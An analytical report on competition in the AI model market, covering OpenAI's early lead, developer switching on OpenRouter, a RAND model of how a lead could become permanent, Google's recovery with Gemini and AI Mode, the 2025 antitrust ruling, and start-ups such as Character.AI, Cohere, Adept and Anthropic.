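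OpenAI tried to pre-empt other resources as well. When it raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, it required its investors, including the chipmaker Nvidia, not to invest in its rivals. The move came late, since Anthropic already had money from Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Training text may have been a more useful resource to secure early. Since 2023 a growing number of websites have blocked the programs that collect it, and one study that Korinek and Vipra cite found that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's. A company that had already copied those sites had an advantage over new entrants, but all the established laboratories had that advantage, so it did little to protect OpenAI from Google.

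### Developers who can switch easily

Switching models can be easy for a software developer. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, makes it even easier by selling access to hundreds of them through one API. A developer can also name a second model for OpenRouter to use if the first fails. OpenRouter's public records of daily use are the best evidence of how developers choose models, although its customers are mostly young companies and about half of recent use is for programming.

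OpenAI was never the leading supplier on OpenRouter in 2025. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at about 50% early in the year, Google's rose to just over 40% by midyear, and xAI took customers from both after releasing a cheap coding model in late August. Demirer and colleagues found that a leading model typically held first place for only a few months. The ten most popular models in December 2025 handled about 60% of all tokens, and none of them had existed in February. Demirer and colleagues warn that these shares do not represent the whole market. OpenAI's overall share is probably higher, since many of its customers buy directly from it or from Microsoft.

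Despite so much turnover, successful new models did not always take customers from competitors. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used OpenRouter's records from January to April 2025 to compare the use of rival models before and after three launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell sharply, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's model did not visibly change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash became very popular without visibly reducing the use of other models. Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern in data covering a longer period. They found that use of Claude 3.5 fell by almost the same amount as use of Claude 3.7 rose, and that Claude 4 displaced Claude 3.7 in the same way.

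Claude 3.7 also remained more popular with developers than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini cost less and scored higher on a coding test. Claude cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% without its reasoning mode, while Gemini cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had strengths the test didn't measure, a stronger brand, or better integration with coding tools. Part of the gap in popularity may have been temporary, because Google's first free version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had tight usage limits.

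This evidence of loyalty is weaker than it looks because OpenRouter's traffic rose from about 50 billion to more than 250 billion tokens a day during the three months Fradkin studied. A model whose use stayed flat was therefore losing market share quickly. Developers may have kept existing programs on the old model and used the new one for new work. In that case, suppliers were competing hard for new business but taking little existing business from each other.

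Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed models of the same measured ability, yet they handled only a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Even when several companies run the same open-weight model, customers do not all choose the cheapest. A company that raises its price by 10% loses only about 11% of its use in the short run. Speed and reliability could explain some of this, and OpenRouter's software makes some of the choices automatically. But the pattern also suggests that many developers don't think finding the lowest price is worth their time.

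### Large companies

Large companies are more likely to buy through a cloud service. Demirer and colleagues also had records from Microsoft's Azure for July 2023 to June 2025, which show how many models each firm used. The share of firms using only one model in a given month fell from over 75% to slightly more than 50%. Most firms that used several models gave more than 90% of their work to one. The researchers conclude that most of these firms were trying models out rather than dividing their work among them.

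That finding is weak evidence about loyalty to OpenAI, because the researchers counted models, not suppliers. They counted a firm that used both GPT-4o and an older GPT model as using two, even though OpenAI made both. OpenAI's models were also the only widely used closed models on Azure at the time, so a firm that wanted Claude or Gemini had to go elsewhere, and the data would not show the switch.

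Fradkin's evidence on multi-homing has a different weakness. He found that popular coding apps such as Cline and Roo Code sent requests to a mix of models, most often Claude 3.7. But an app could show this mix even if each of its users stuck to one model, because different users could choose different models.

Spending surveys suggest that OpenAI lost much more ground with businesses than with consumers. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had about a third of the business market, OpenAI 25% and Google about 20%. These figures come from Menlo Ventures, which has an interest in the result as an investor in Anthropic, and are not directly comparable with the 69% that OpenAI and Microsoft had together in 2023. Still, differences in method would not easily explain such a large change, and Anthropic has since passed OpenAI in total revenue.

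OpenAI kept consumers more successfully than it kept businesses, even though consumers can leave in seconds and businesses have software to adapt and staff to retrain. Businesses have more reason to compare models, because a better one can save them a lot of money. Their spending on model APIs was also growing very fast, from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year, according to a Menlo estimate that Demirer and colleagues cite. Switching costs protect a supplier's existing business, but most of this spending was new.

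### The forecast of concentration

Korinek and Vipra gave reasons to expect a few companies to dominate the market. Training a model is a large fixed cost, while each answer is cheap. The computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million. That would be $130 per customer with a million customers but $1.30 with 100 million, so the biggest supplier can charge less or earn more. One model can also serve many industries. Spending on computing for the leading models had been tripling every year, so fewer and fewer companies could afford to compete.

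The paper presented greater concentration as a possibility, and its final version described "fierce competition". Later evidence supports part of its argument. The number of companies offering closed models on OpenRouter stayed at ten from April to December 2025, while dozens of new suppliers entered with open-weight models.

Demirer and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and three equal firms score about 3,300. Many uses on OpenRouter, including programming, health and marketing, scored between 3,000 and 5,000, about what two or three equal firms would produce. The overall market was much less concentrated, because different companies led in different uses.

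The first company in a concentrated market does not necessarily end up dominating it. Economies of scale favour the company that can spend the most and reach the most customers, and in 2023 Google was better placed than OpenAI to do both. AI companies also have to pay the fixed cost of training again for each generation of models. A railway that has laid its track can undercut newcomers for decades, but OpenAI had to pay for a new model at the same time as its rivals. High training costs therefore kept small companies out but gave OpenAI little protection from large ones.

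### When a temporary lead could become permanent

Future AI might make early leads last longer. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, models the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any work a person can. The model's competitors are two economies rather than two companies, but the forces in it also appear in the chatbot market.

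Let T be the leader's advantage in technology and D its advantage in deployment, meaning how widely it uses AI. If computing power is plentiful and the initial head start is over, the core of the model is

change in T = βD − aT

change in D = ρT − bD

β measures how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ measures how strongly better technology widens use. Together they form the same loop as in the argument about user data. The rates a and b, which Sytsma writes as negative numbers, measure how fast the two advantages fade as the follower imitates and catches up. The lead keeps growing if βρ > ab, and otherwise it dies away.

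In one of Sytsma's examples, both feedbacks are 0.9 and both advantages fade at a rate of 0.2 a year. The product of the feedbacks (0.81) is far larger than the product of the fade rates (0.04), so the gap widens indefinitely. In another example, the feedbacks are only 0.05 and 0.1, and the advantages fade at 0.25 a year. The product of the feedbacks (0.005) is then smaller than the product of the fade rates (0.0625), so the follower catches up.

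In the full model, the leader can gain lasting dominance in two more ways. It can spend its extra income on computing power, which lets it use more AI and earn still more. Its AI can also become good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement, so the technology gap grows instead of fading.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. The follower was on course to catch up in only about a fifth of them, however long the head start was. In about half, the leader's income per person reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start mainly widened the gap, raising the share of simulations that reached the 100-fold difference from about 42% at 3 months to about 60% at 24 months.

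These percentages depend heavily on the ranges, so they are not probabilities. The rate at which the technology gap grows or fades could be anything from −0.3 to 0.5, with every value equally likely, so in about 62% of the simulations the leader's AI was speeding up its own progress from the start. Sytsma also acknowledges that the feedback strengths have no empirical precedent, and the model assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly.

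Of the 2,024 simulations that reached the 100-fold gap, 1,942 involved AI that sped up its own progress, and 80 relied on reinvestment in computing power. Only two came from the loop between use and improvement alone, because the leader tended to run short of computing power as it used more AI.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 fits this result. OpenAI had by far the most users, but rivals copied its methods and raised enough money for their own chips, so its technological advantage shrank faster than its users could renew it. This experience is a weaker guide to a future leader whose AI does much of the research, because such a leader might improve faster than others could imitate it.

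The follower would also be less likely to recover if AI could improve itself. Sytsma tested a policy that restricted the leader's access to chips and slowed its research once its income was five times the follower's. At medium strength, the policy prevented the 100-fold gap in 67.5% of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6.2% of the cases with it.

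## Google's recovery since 2023

Google had the money, chips and researchers to catch up with OpenAI, but its first attempts went badly, and it took almost two years to build models about as good as OpenAI's. It has also had to put AI into Search, the business it had most reason to protect, and the effect of that on its income is only now becoming visible.

### Bard, the merger and Gemini

Techzine's *How Google created the transformer model but lost the AI race* recounts that ChatGPT looked like a threat to Google's dominance of search. Google hurried to respond, announcing its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. In Google's advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the mistake made the news. Google's managers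 had feared this kind of embarrassment when they held back Meena, though rushing Bard probably made it more likely. When Bard opened to the public in March, it ran on a small version of LaMDA, and reviewers mostly thought it weaker than ChatGPT.

In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, its London laboratory. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, took charge of the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind. The merger made it easier to pool staff and computing power for one family of models, Gemini. Google DeepMind released the first Gemini models in December 2023, and Google renamed Bard as Gemini two months later.

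By November 2024 Google's best model was second on the LMSYS leaderboard, close behind OpenAI's. The timing suggests the merger helped, but Google was also spending far more on computing and had paid to bring back Noam Shazeer, so it is hard to tell how much the merger contributed. Gemini 3 followed in late 2025. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), Sundar Pichai said Google led the same leaderboard, by then called LMArena, for text and images.

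Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026 and announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Carbon topped one index of AI models and that Google at first limited it to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders. Consumers could use Argon only on a paid plan.

### AI answers inside Search

Google brought its models into Search in two forms. AI Overviews, which it launched in the United States in May 2024, are short summaries above the usual links. Some early ones gave absurd advice, such as putting glue on pizza. AI Mode is a chatbot-style version of Search that lets people ask follow-up questions. Google opened it to all American users in May 2025 and expanded it worldwide that October.

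People use AI Mode differently from ordinary search. According to Alphabet's figures for the end of 2025, AI Mode queries were three times as long, and nearly one in six used voice or images instead of text. Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users by July 2026.

### Which assets made a difference

Google's complementary assets get much of the credit for its recovery. The evidence is stronger for some of them than for others.

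Search is the best example of an existing product helping Google recover. AI Mode reached a billion monthly users about nine months after its worldwide expansion, while the Gemini app took more than three and a half years from Bard's public opening. Both use Gemini models, so much of the difference probably comes from AI Mode's place inside a product that people already opened every day. The comparison somewhat favors AI Mode because it launched when the models were better, and someone who tries it once in a month may count as a user. Even so, a new app seems unlikely to have grown so fast.

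Sales to cloud customers also helped Google recover. Google launched Gemini Enterprise, a set of AI tools for the workplace, in the autumn of 2025, and within four months had sold more than 8 million paid seats to over 2,800 companies. At the end of 2025, existing cloud customers were spending over 30% more than they had committed to, and by the middle of 2026 they were spending over 50% more. Alphabet also told investors that cloud customers who use its AI buy 1.8 times as many of its products as other customers. This is weaker evidence that AI increased sales, because large companies are more likely to buy both AI and other products.

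Google had been developing **its own AI chips** for a decade, and other leading laboratories pay to use them, which suggests that the chips give it an edge. Google also says that it cut the cost of running Gemini by 78% during 2025, which would greatly reduce the cost problem that worried it in 2022. This fall in cost does not itself show an advantage from the chips. Google credited better models and fuller use of its machines as well as greater efficiency, and OpenAI had lowered the cost of generating text at a similar rate using other companies' chips, by 92% in the 20 months after GPT-4, or about 78% a year.

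**Cash flow** let Google spend without seeking outside funding. In 2025 Alphabet's operations generated $164.7 billion in cash. After paying for data centres, chips and other equipment, it had $73.3 billion left in free cash flow. OpenAI had promised Microsoft a large share of its future profits to pay for computing. This gave Google an advantage, but by the middle of 2026 its spending had outgrown even its own cash flow.

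The evidence that Android helped Google recover is mostly about reach. Circle to Search, which lets people search for anything on their phone's screen, was available on more than 580 million Android devices at the start of 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many people use it. Estimates of chatbot visits suggest that many people who have Gemini seldom open it. Google has also looked for distribution beyond its own products. It offered 18 months of free Gemini to more than 500 million customers of the Indian phone company Reliance Jio, and agreed to supply the technology for Apple's next AI models. Gemini's quality explains the Apple deal better than Android does, because Apple has its own phones.

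**Chrome** has the least evidence behind it. In January 2026, Google added a feature that can carry out tasks on websites for the user, but that alone does not show that the browser won customers for Gemini. OpenAI evidently thought Chrome was valuable, since one of its executives testified in 2025 that the company would be interested in buying it.

### The results for the third quarter of 2026

By October 2026 Google was again one of the leading AI companies, and it was paying heavily for the position.

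| | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users of the Gemini app | 750 million | 950 million | 1 billion |
| Tokens per minute through Google's model APIs | 10 billion | 22 billion | 32 billion |
| Growth in cloud revenue over a year | 48% | 82% | 103% |
| Growth in search revenue over a year | 17% | 17% | 12% |
| Free cash flow | $24.6 billion | −$5.9 billion | −$9.1 billion |

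The user numbers are Google's own and are well above Sensor Tower's estimate of 662 million for May. Rijo cites the research firm Comscore, which put Gemini's share of American prompts to seven assistants at 30% in June 2026, up from 17% in January. Comscore gave no margin of error, but its figures suggest that people were using Gemini more, not just opening it once.

*Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that cloud revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion and search revenue rose 12% to $63.4 billion. Cloud revenue grew by about $15.6 billion over the year, and search revenue by about $6.8 billion. Some of the cloud growth came from renting computing power to other AI companies, so it doesn't only reflect demand for Gemini. The cloud business's operating income also rose to $11.1 billion, from $3.6 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet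 reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

Alphabet's operating income rose 30%. Its net income fell by 24%, but that is little indication of how it is doing in AI, because net income, unlike operating income, includes gains and losses on its shareholdings in other companies. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on these, after gaining $10.7 billion in the same quarter of 2025.

The cash figures are more worrying. Capital spending more than doubled to $51.4 billion, while operations brought in only about $42.3 billion. Alphabet had already raised $84.8 billion from investors in June. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it sold another $12.4 billion of stock and borrowed $28.7 billion by issuing notes during the third quarter. In February, Alphabet planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on equipment and buildings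 in 2026. By October, it forecast about $200 billion for 2026 and $300 billion for 2027.

Many of those bills are hard to avoid. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports $924.4 billion of purchase commitments in Alphabet's quarterly filing, for things such as chips, servers and electricity. Customers, in turn, had signed contracts that should bring Alphabet $567.7 billion in future revenue. Whether the spending pays off therefore depends partly on customers' ability to honor those contracts.

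Investors reacted badly. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on 29 October, their worst day since the company listed in 2004, wiping out $482 billion in market value. The analyst Luke Lango argued that investors were punishing Alphabet for funding its expansion with shareholders' money, and that demand was not in doubt. David Wagner, a portfolio manager, was more concerned about Search. He said investors who worry that AI is eating into Google's main business need to see Search speeding up (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*). Even after the fall, Alphabet's shares were worth nearly three times their price on the day ChatGPT came out.

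### What an AI answer earns

Google's old fear that direct answers would reduce its advertising income has so far proved more justified for AI Mode than for AI Overviews. In October 2025 Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told analysts that AI Overviews earned about as much as ordinary results, according to VectorShift's *2025 Q3 summary*. A year later Schindler blamed slower Search growth on AI Mode, where searches earned less. This makes sense because an AI Overview appears at the top of a page that still has links and ads, whereas AI Mode replaces most of that page with a conversation.

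AI Mode can still raise Google's income if it leads people to search more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary search earns 10 cents and an AI Mode search earns 5. If 20 out of every 100 searches move to AI Mode, Google's income from them falls from $10 to $9, and it needs 20 extra AI Mode searches to make up the dollar. If an AI Mode search earned 8 cents, five extra searches would be enough. In general, where m is what an AI Mode search earns as a fraction of an ordinary one, each search that moves must bring

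(1 − m) / m

new ones for Google to break even. Pichai says that AI Mode does increase the total number of searches, but Google has not published m or the size of the increase.

Alphabet's filing gives some indirect evidence for Schindler's explanation. Paid clicks on Google's own sites rose 8% in the third quarter and the average price of a click rose 4%, which together account for the 12% growth in search revenue. Over the first nine months of the year, clicks rose 11% and prices also rose 4%. Revenue growth therefore slowed because clicks grew more slowly, even though Pichai said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. However, the count of clicks also includes ads in Gmail, Maps and the Google Play store.

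*Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly* (Landymore, 2026) cites a *New York Times* interview with a marketer who had cut one client's spending on search ads from $2,000 a month to $500 because AI took up so much of the page. This is a single client, and Google's total search revenue was still growing.

Search ads fell below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time because the cloud business grew so quickly, though Landymore also treats the lower share as a bad sign. If cloud revenue had stayed at its level of a year before, Search would have made up about 57% of the total, slightly more than in 2025.

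Google has accepted the lower income for now. Pichai described its approach as building the experience first, "followed by monetization". *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google put ads in AI Mode in ten more countries in the last week of October. It also traces all the reports that Google was testing a search bar without the AI Mode button to one user's screenshot, so they are poor evidence that Google is retreating from AI Mode.

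### The antitrust ruling

Competition from chatbots helped Google in court. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally kept a monopoly in search, partly through contracts that made it the exclusive default search engine on phones and browsers. The US Justice Department then asked the court to make Google sell Chrome and to ban it from paying for default placement.

In September 2025 Mehta refused both requests. According to the ruling, no witness at the original trial had called generative AI a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing talked about it. Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) reports that Mehta thought chatbots were not yet close to replacing Google but might still change the market, which gave the court a reason for restraint. MLex reports that he also spared Chrome because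 he found that Google had not used the browser to carry out its illegal restraints.

The ruling was also meant to stop Google from using its power in search to win the market for AI assistants. Tech Policy Press' *Google dodges breakup in landmark antitrust ruling over its search engine* quotes Mehta as saying that the remedies were as much about this as about competition between search engines. Google may still pay Apple and others to feature its products, but it may not demand exclusivity, so a phone maker can take Google's money and also offer ChatGPT. Google also may not require a phone maker to take Gemini in order to get another Google product, and it must share some search data with certain competitors.

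Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* argues that the data-sharing rule is unlikely to matter much, because few companies now want to build a traditional search engine. Government lawyers have asked an appeals court to overturn the decision to allow the payments, arguing that the remedies are too weak. State officials say that Google can use profits from its illegal conduct to buy the next round of defaults. Mehta's final judgment, from December 2025, runs for six years, and he has said the court could reconsider a ban on payments if competition does not recover.

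### What the delay cost

Search has not suffered the damage that many people predicted. Within days of ChatGPT's release, Paul Buchheit, who created Gmail, warned that Google might be only a year or two from total disruption. In 2024 the research firm Gartner forecast that use of traditional search engines would fall by a quarter by 2026.

In the third quarter of 2022, the last full quarter before ChatGPT, Google's search revenue was $39.5 billion, up 4% from a year earlier. Four years later it was $63.4 billion, an increase of 60%, or about 12.5% a year. Waiting does not seem to have seriously harmed Google's search business, though revenue might have grown faster without ChatGPT.

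This supports Pichai's view that Google lost little by letting someone else go first. OpenAI taught the public what a chatbot was for and made people more tolerant of its mistakes. Google then reached a billion users with Gemini, and it profits from some of its rivals' success because it owns part of Anthropic and sells computing power to other AI companies. The delay may also be why Google still owns Chrome. Had Google dominated chatbots as well as search by 2025, Mehta would have had much less reason to rely on market competition.

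But Google had more at stake than Search. While it was holding back LaMDA, OpenAI had little revenue and large losses, and Anthropic had only just started. An impressive Google chatbot in 2021 might have made it harder for either to attract customers and investors. Instead, OpenAI had the best-known name in the business and a much larger commitment from Microsoft before Bard opened. Google still trails ChatGPT among consumers and, Menlo Ventures estimates, trails both OpenAI and Anthropic among businesses.

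An earlier launch would probably not have prevented these rivals from forming. The transformer was public, and OpenAI already had Microsoft's backing. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI for their own reasons, and the company's success with programmers has little to do with who released the first chatbot. Google most plausibly lost the chance to win a bigger share of two new markets, consumer assistants and models for businesses, before either had an established leader.

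Google may also have lost some control over how quickly it changes Search. Without a strong competitor, it could have kept AI Mode small until ads there earned as much as ordinary search ads. But people who want a direct answer can now use ChatGPT, and Google would risk losing those searches if it held AI Mode back. It therefore has reason to offer AI Mode even while each search there earns less.

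## Companies founded by researchers who left: Character.AI, Cohere, Adept and Anthropic

When its researchers left, Google kept its chips, cash and search engine but lost much of their know-how. All eight inventors of the transformer have left, and seven of them founded companies. These companies, along with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees started, give some idea of what tacit knowledge is worth to people who must find the complementary assets elsewhere.

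| Inventor | Where they went | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | Near, 2017 | Near became a blockchain company, with tokens worth about $4 billion in early 2024 |
| Aidan Gomez | Cohere, 2019 | Cohere stayed independent and sells to businesses |
| Łukasz Kaiser | OpenAI, 2021 | He worked on Codex and later on reasoning models |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Inceptive, 2021 | Inceptive uses AI to design medicines; an early 2024 estimate valued it at $300 million |
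| Noam Shazeer | Character.AI, 2021 | He returned to Google in 2024 and joined OpenAI in 2026 |
| Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar | Adept, 2021, then Essential AI | Amazon hired Adept's leaders in 2024; Parmar later joined Anthropic |
| Llion Jones | Sakana AI, 2023 | Investors valued the Tokyo company at about $2.65 billion in November 2025 |

Anyone could read the 2017 paper, so these researchers' advantage was their practical experience. Uszkoreit recalls that the transformer was at first only about as good as the best older systems. It outperformed them after Shazeer joined the project and wrote his own version of the code, with adjustments that his colleagues later compared to magic. Google published the finished code but not the judgement behind it, which a company needs each time it builds a bigger model.

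### Character.AI

Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had worked on Google's unreleased chatbots, so when they founded Character.AI in 2021 they already knew how to build the product they wanted to sell. They released it to the public in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT. Its chatbots play historical figures, fictional heroes and companions, and users design many of these characters. Mistakes matter less here than in a search engine, because people are less likely to rely on a character for facts.

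People downloaded Character.AI's phone app more than 1.7 million times in the first week, according to *Transformer论文作者Noam Shazeer宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Investors put in $150 million in 2023, valuing the company at $1 billion. The same article names the cost of inference and pressure over unsafe content as the main limits on the business.

Character.AI's cost problem came from its audience. Most software companies can serve one more user for almost nothing, but a chatbot needs computing power for every reply, and people who chat for fun send a lot of messages. Most of Character.AI's users paid nothing, while subscribers paid about $10 a month. If one user in 50 subscribed, the company would have 20 cents a month per user to cover replies, staff and training its next model. It also rented computing power from Google's cloud business, so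 some of its investors' money went to its founders' former employer.

In August 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion for a licence to Character.AI's technology and hired Shazeer, De Freitas and part of their research team. Google did not buy the company, although MediaPost's *Google VP Engineering, Gemini Co-Lead Leaves For OpenAI* (2026) calls the deal a "licensing acquisition". The price was 2.7 times investors' valuation of Character.AI a year earlier, but about half of an estimate from early 2024.

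Character.AI lost its know-how in the deal but kept its name and users, and it planned to rely more on models that others had built. Parents sued the company over harm to teenagers that they blamed on its chatbots, and some of the lawsuits also named Google. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations. Google's managers had worried about what a chatbot might say to the public, and these cases make that worry look more reasonable than it did in the months after ChatGPT's success.

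### The price of know-how

Shazeer's knowledge was worth more at Google than at Character.AI because Google had far more computing power and users to apply it with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team's know-how would earn $1 billion in its own start-up and $5 billion at Google. Any price between $1 billion and $5 billion leaves both sides better off. If Google is the only possible buyer, it can hold out for a price near $1 billion. If another large company could earn $4 billion from the same team, Google has to pay at least $4 billion.

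In Teece's extreme case, one company has a monopoly on the scarce asset and takes all the profit. Here, several companies had the chips and customers to exploit a leading researcher's knowledge, and they outnumbered the researchers who had trained a model of that size. The researchers could therefore keep a good part of the value.

The $2.7 billion is a poor measure of one person's worth, because it also covered a licence, other staff and a payment to the start-up's investors. It was a small sum for Google, about two weeks of Alphabet's free cash flow in 2025.

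In June 2026, less than two years after Google paid to bring him back, Shazeer left his job as co-leader of Gemini to join OpenAI, according to Chang's *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (2026). *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that he now leads OpenAI's research into new model designs. California law voids most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor, so a company there can own patents and model weights but usually can't prevent an expert from leaving for a rival. Google still has the models Shazeer helped to build and colleagues who learned from him.

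### Cohere and Adept

Cohere avoided the two costs that hurt Character.AI most. Aidan Gomez, who worked on the transformer as an intern, co-founded Cohere in Toronto to sell language models to businesses, which pay for what they use. Many customers run the models on their own machines or in their own cloud accounts, so they provide the computing power for inference. Cohere also keeps its models fairly small. Command A, released in March 2025, can run on two of Nvidia's data-centre chips.

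This strategy let Cohere stay independent, but the company remained relatively small. Its annualized revenue reached about $100 million in May 2025. Anthropic, which also sells mainly to businesses, took in $787 million in the second quarter of that year, an annual rate about 30 times Cohere's. Selling to businesses evidently does not explain Anthropic's growth alone.

David Luan, formerly of OpenAI and Google, founded Adept with Vaswani and Parmar to build agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. Agents later made other companies a great deal of money. Vaswani and Parmar soon left to start Essential AI. Adept raised more than $400 million, but it was trying to train its own large models and invent a new kind of product at the same time. In June 2024 Amazon hired Luan and several colleagues and licensed Adept's technology. Adept said that continuing with its original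 plan would have meant focusing much of its attention on raising money.

Adept's timing was also unlucky. The models of 2022 and 2023 made too many mistakes to complete long tasks reliably, and agents became a big business only once better models arrived. A company that starts this early has to pay for several generations of models before it can sell much. Amazon could afford that and Adept could not, so Luan's team was more useful at Amazon than in its own company.

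### Anthropic's late start

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, not Google, and their experience was more recent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and his sister Daniela, now president, led a group of former OpenAI researchers who founded the company in 2021 with a focus on AI safety. The group included Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, the first two names on the GPT-3 paper. They had helped train the most expensive language model of its day, and that work was much closer to what a new laboratory needed to do than the transformer paper's work on German translation in 2017.

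Anthropic's legal form reflects its focus on safety. The company describes itself as a public benefit corporation in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing required before a company can sell shares to the American public. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

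Anthropic was not a first mover, partly by choice. It had an early version of its chatbot, Claude, in mid-2022, but held it back to do more safety testing and to avoid speeding up a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. Anthropic made its first commercial sales in 2023, about three years after OpenAI opened its API. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's 2023 revenue at $41 million. ChatGPT alone brought OpenAI about $700 million that year.

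By staying out of the consumer market, Anthropic gave up the chance to become its best-known name. It also did not have to teach businesses what language models were for, because OpenAI was already doing that.

### Why coding suited a late entrant

Anthropic focused on businesses and especially on programmers, who use Claude through its API, other companies' coding tools and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When a programmer gives Claude Code a task, it reads the files, makes changes, runs tests and tries again if they fail.

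A famous name counts for less than usual in the coding market because customers can test whether a program works. Bohlmann, Golder and Mitra found that pioneers did worse in markets where buyers cared more about quality than variety. Programming looks like such a market, though Fradkin's evidence from OpenRouter suggests that developers cared about more than test scores.

Coding agents also use a lot of tokens because they keep rereading the same files. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's input price of $3 per million tokens, an agent that read five million tokens a day would cost $15 a day, or about $330 for a month of 22 working days. A ChatGPT Plus subscription costs only $20 a month, but the agent is still cheap if it saves a programmer a few hours.

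Dividing Anthropic's and OpenAI's second-quarter revenue by Sensor Tower's estimates of their monthly users in May 2026 gives about $47 per Claude user and $6 per ChatGPT user. The gap shows how little Anthropic's revenue depends on having the biggest audience. It does not mean that a typical Claude user pays $47, because much of Anthropic's income comes from companies whose staff may never open the Claude app. Nate Elliott, an analyst quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, said that Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". That seems too harsh, given Claude's 245 million users, but Anthropic has not needed to win consumers to grow.

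An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest driver of Anthropic's growth and says its revenue run rate passed $2.5 billion in February 2026. According to You and Bye, Anthropic's total run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than tripled in the next three months. Claude Code therefore probably brought in between a tenth and a quarter of the total that February, and the API probably brought in a large share of the rest. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became good enough for many new uses around when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, much as ChatGPT had created a new market three years earlier.

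Anthropic's existing customers have also been spending more. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports net revenue retention of about 900% in September 2026. This means that customers from a year earlier, counting those who had since left, were together spending about nine times as much. Total revenue had grown about twelvefold. If the retention figure covers all customers, roughly three-quarters of third-quarter revenue came from customers Anthropic already had a year before. This loyalty is more valuable than that of customers who only keep old programs on an old model, because these customers also brought Anthropic their new work.

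### Paying for computing power

Anthropic could have done little with its know-how without chips. In 2023, when its revenue was still tiny, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion and Google up to $2 billion. Both also sell it computing power and resell its models through their cloud services. Anthropic thus got money, chips and a sales channel from two competing suppliers, whereas OpenAI had got all three from Microsoft.

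By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. The difference, about $9.4 billion, is a rough measure of how much of its investors' money it had used up in catching OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company has spent very little money. The $9.4 billion is small compared with the sums these companies now discuss, but it is about 60 times the $150 million that Character.AI raised in 2023. Anthropic's large unspent balance also means that most of the $141.1 billion arrived too late to explain its success, and that investors were responding to growth that had already begun.

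Anthropic's cost of serving customers fell sharply relative to its revenue. It spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. That quarter it also made an operating profit, the first in the results it has disclosed.

Demand then outgrew the computing power Anthropic had secured. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones, and returned to an operating loss. Unlike EMI, which had kept hospitals waiting, Anthropic paid extra for capacity it could use immediately, so it could keep serving customers who might otherwise have tried a competitor.

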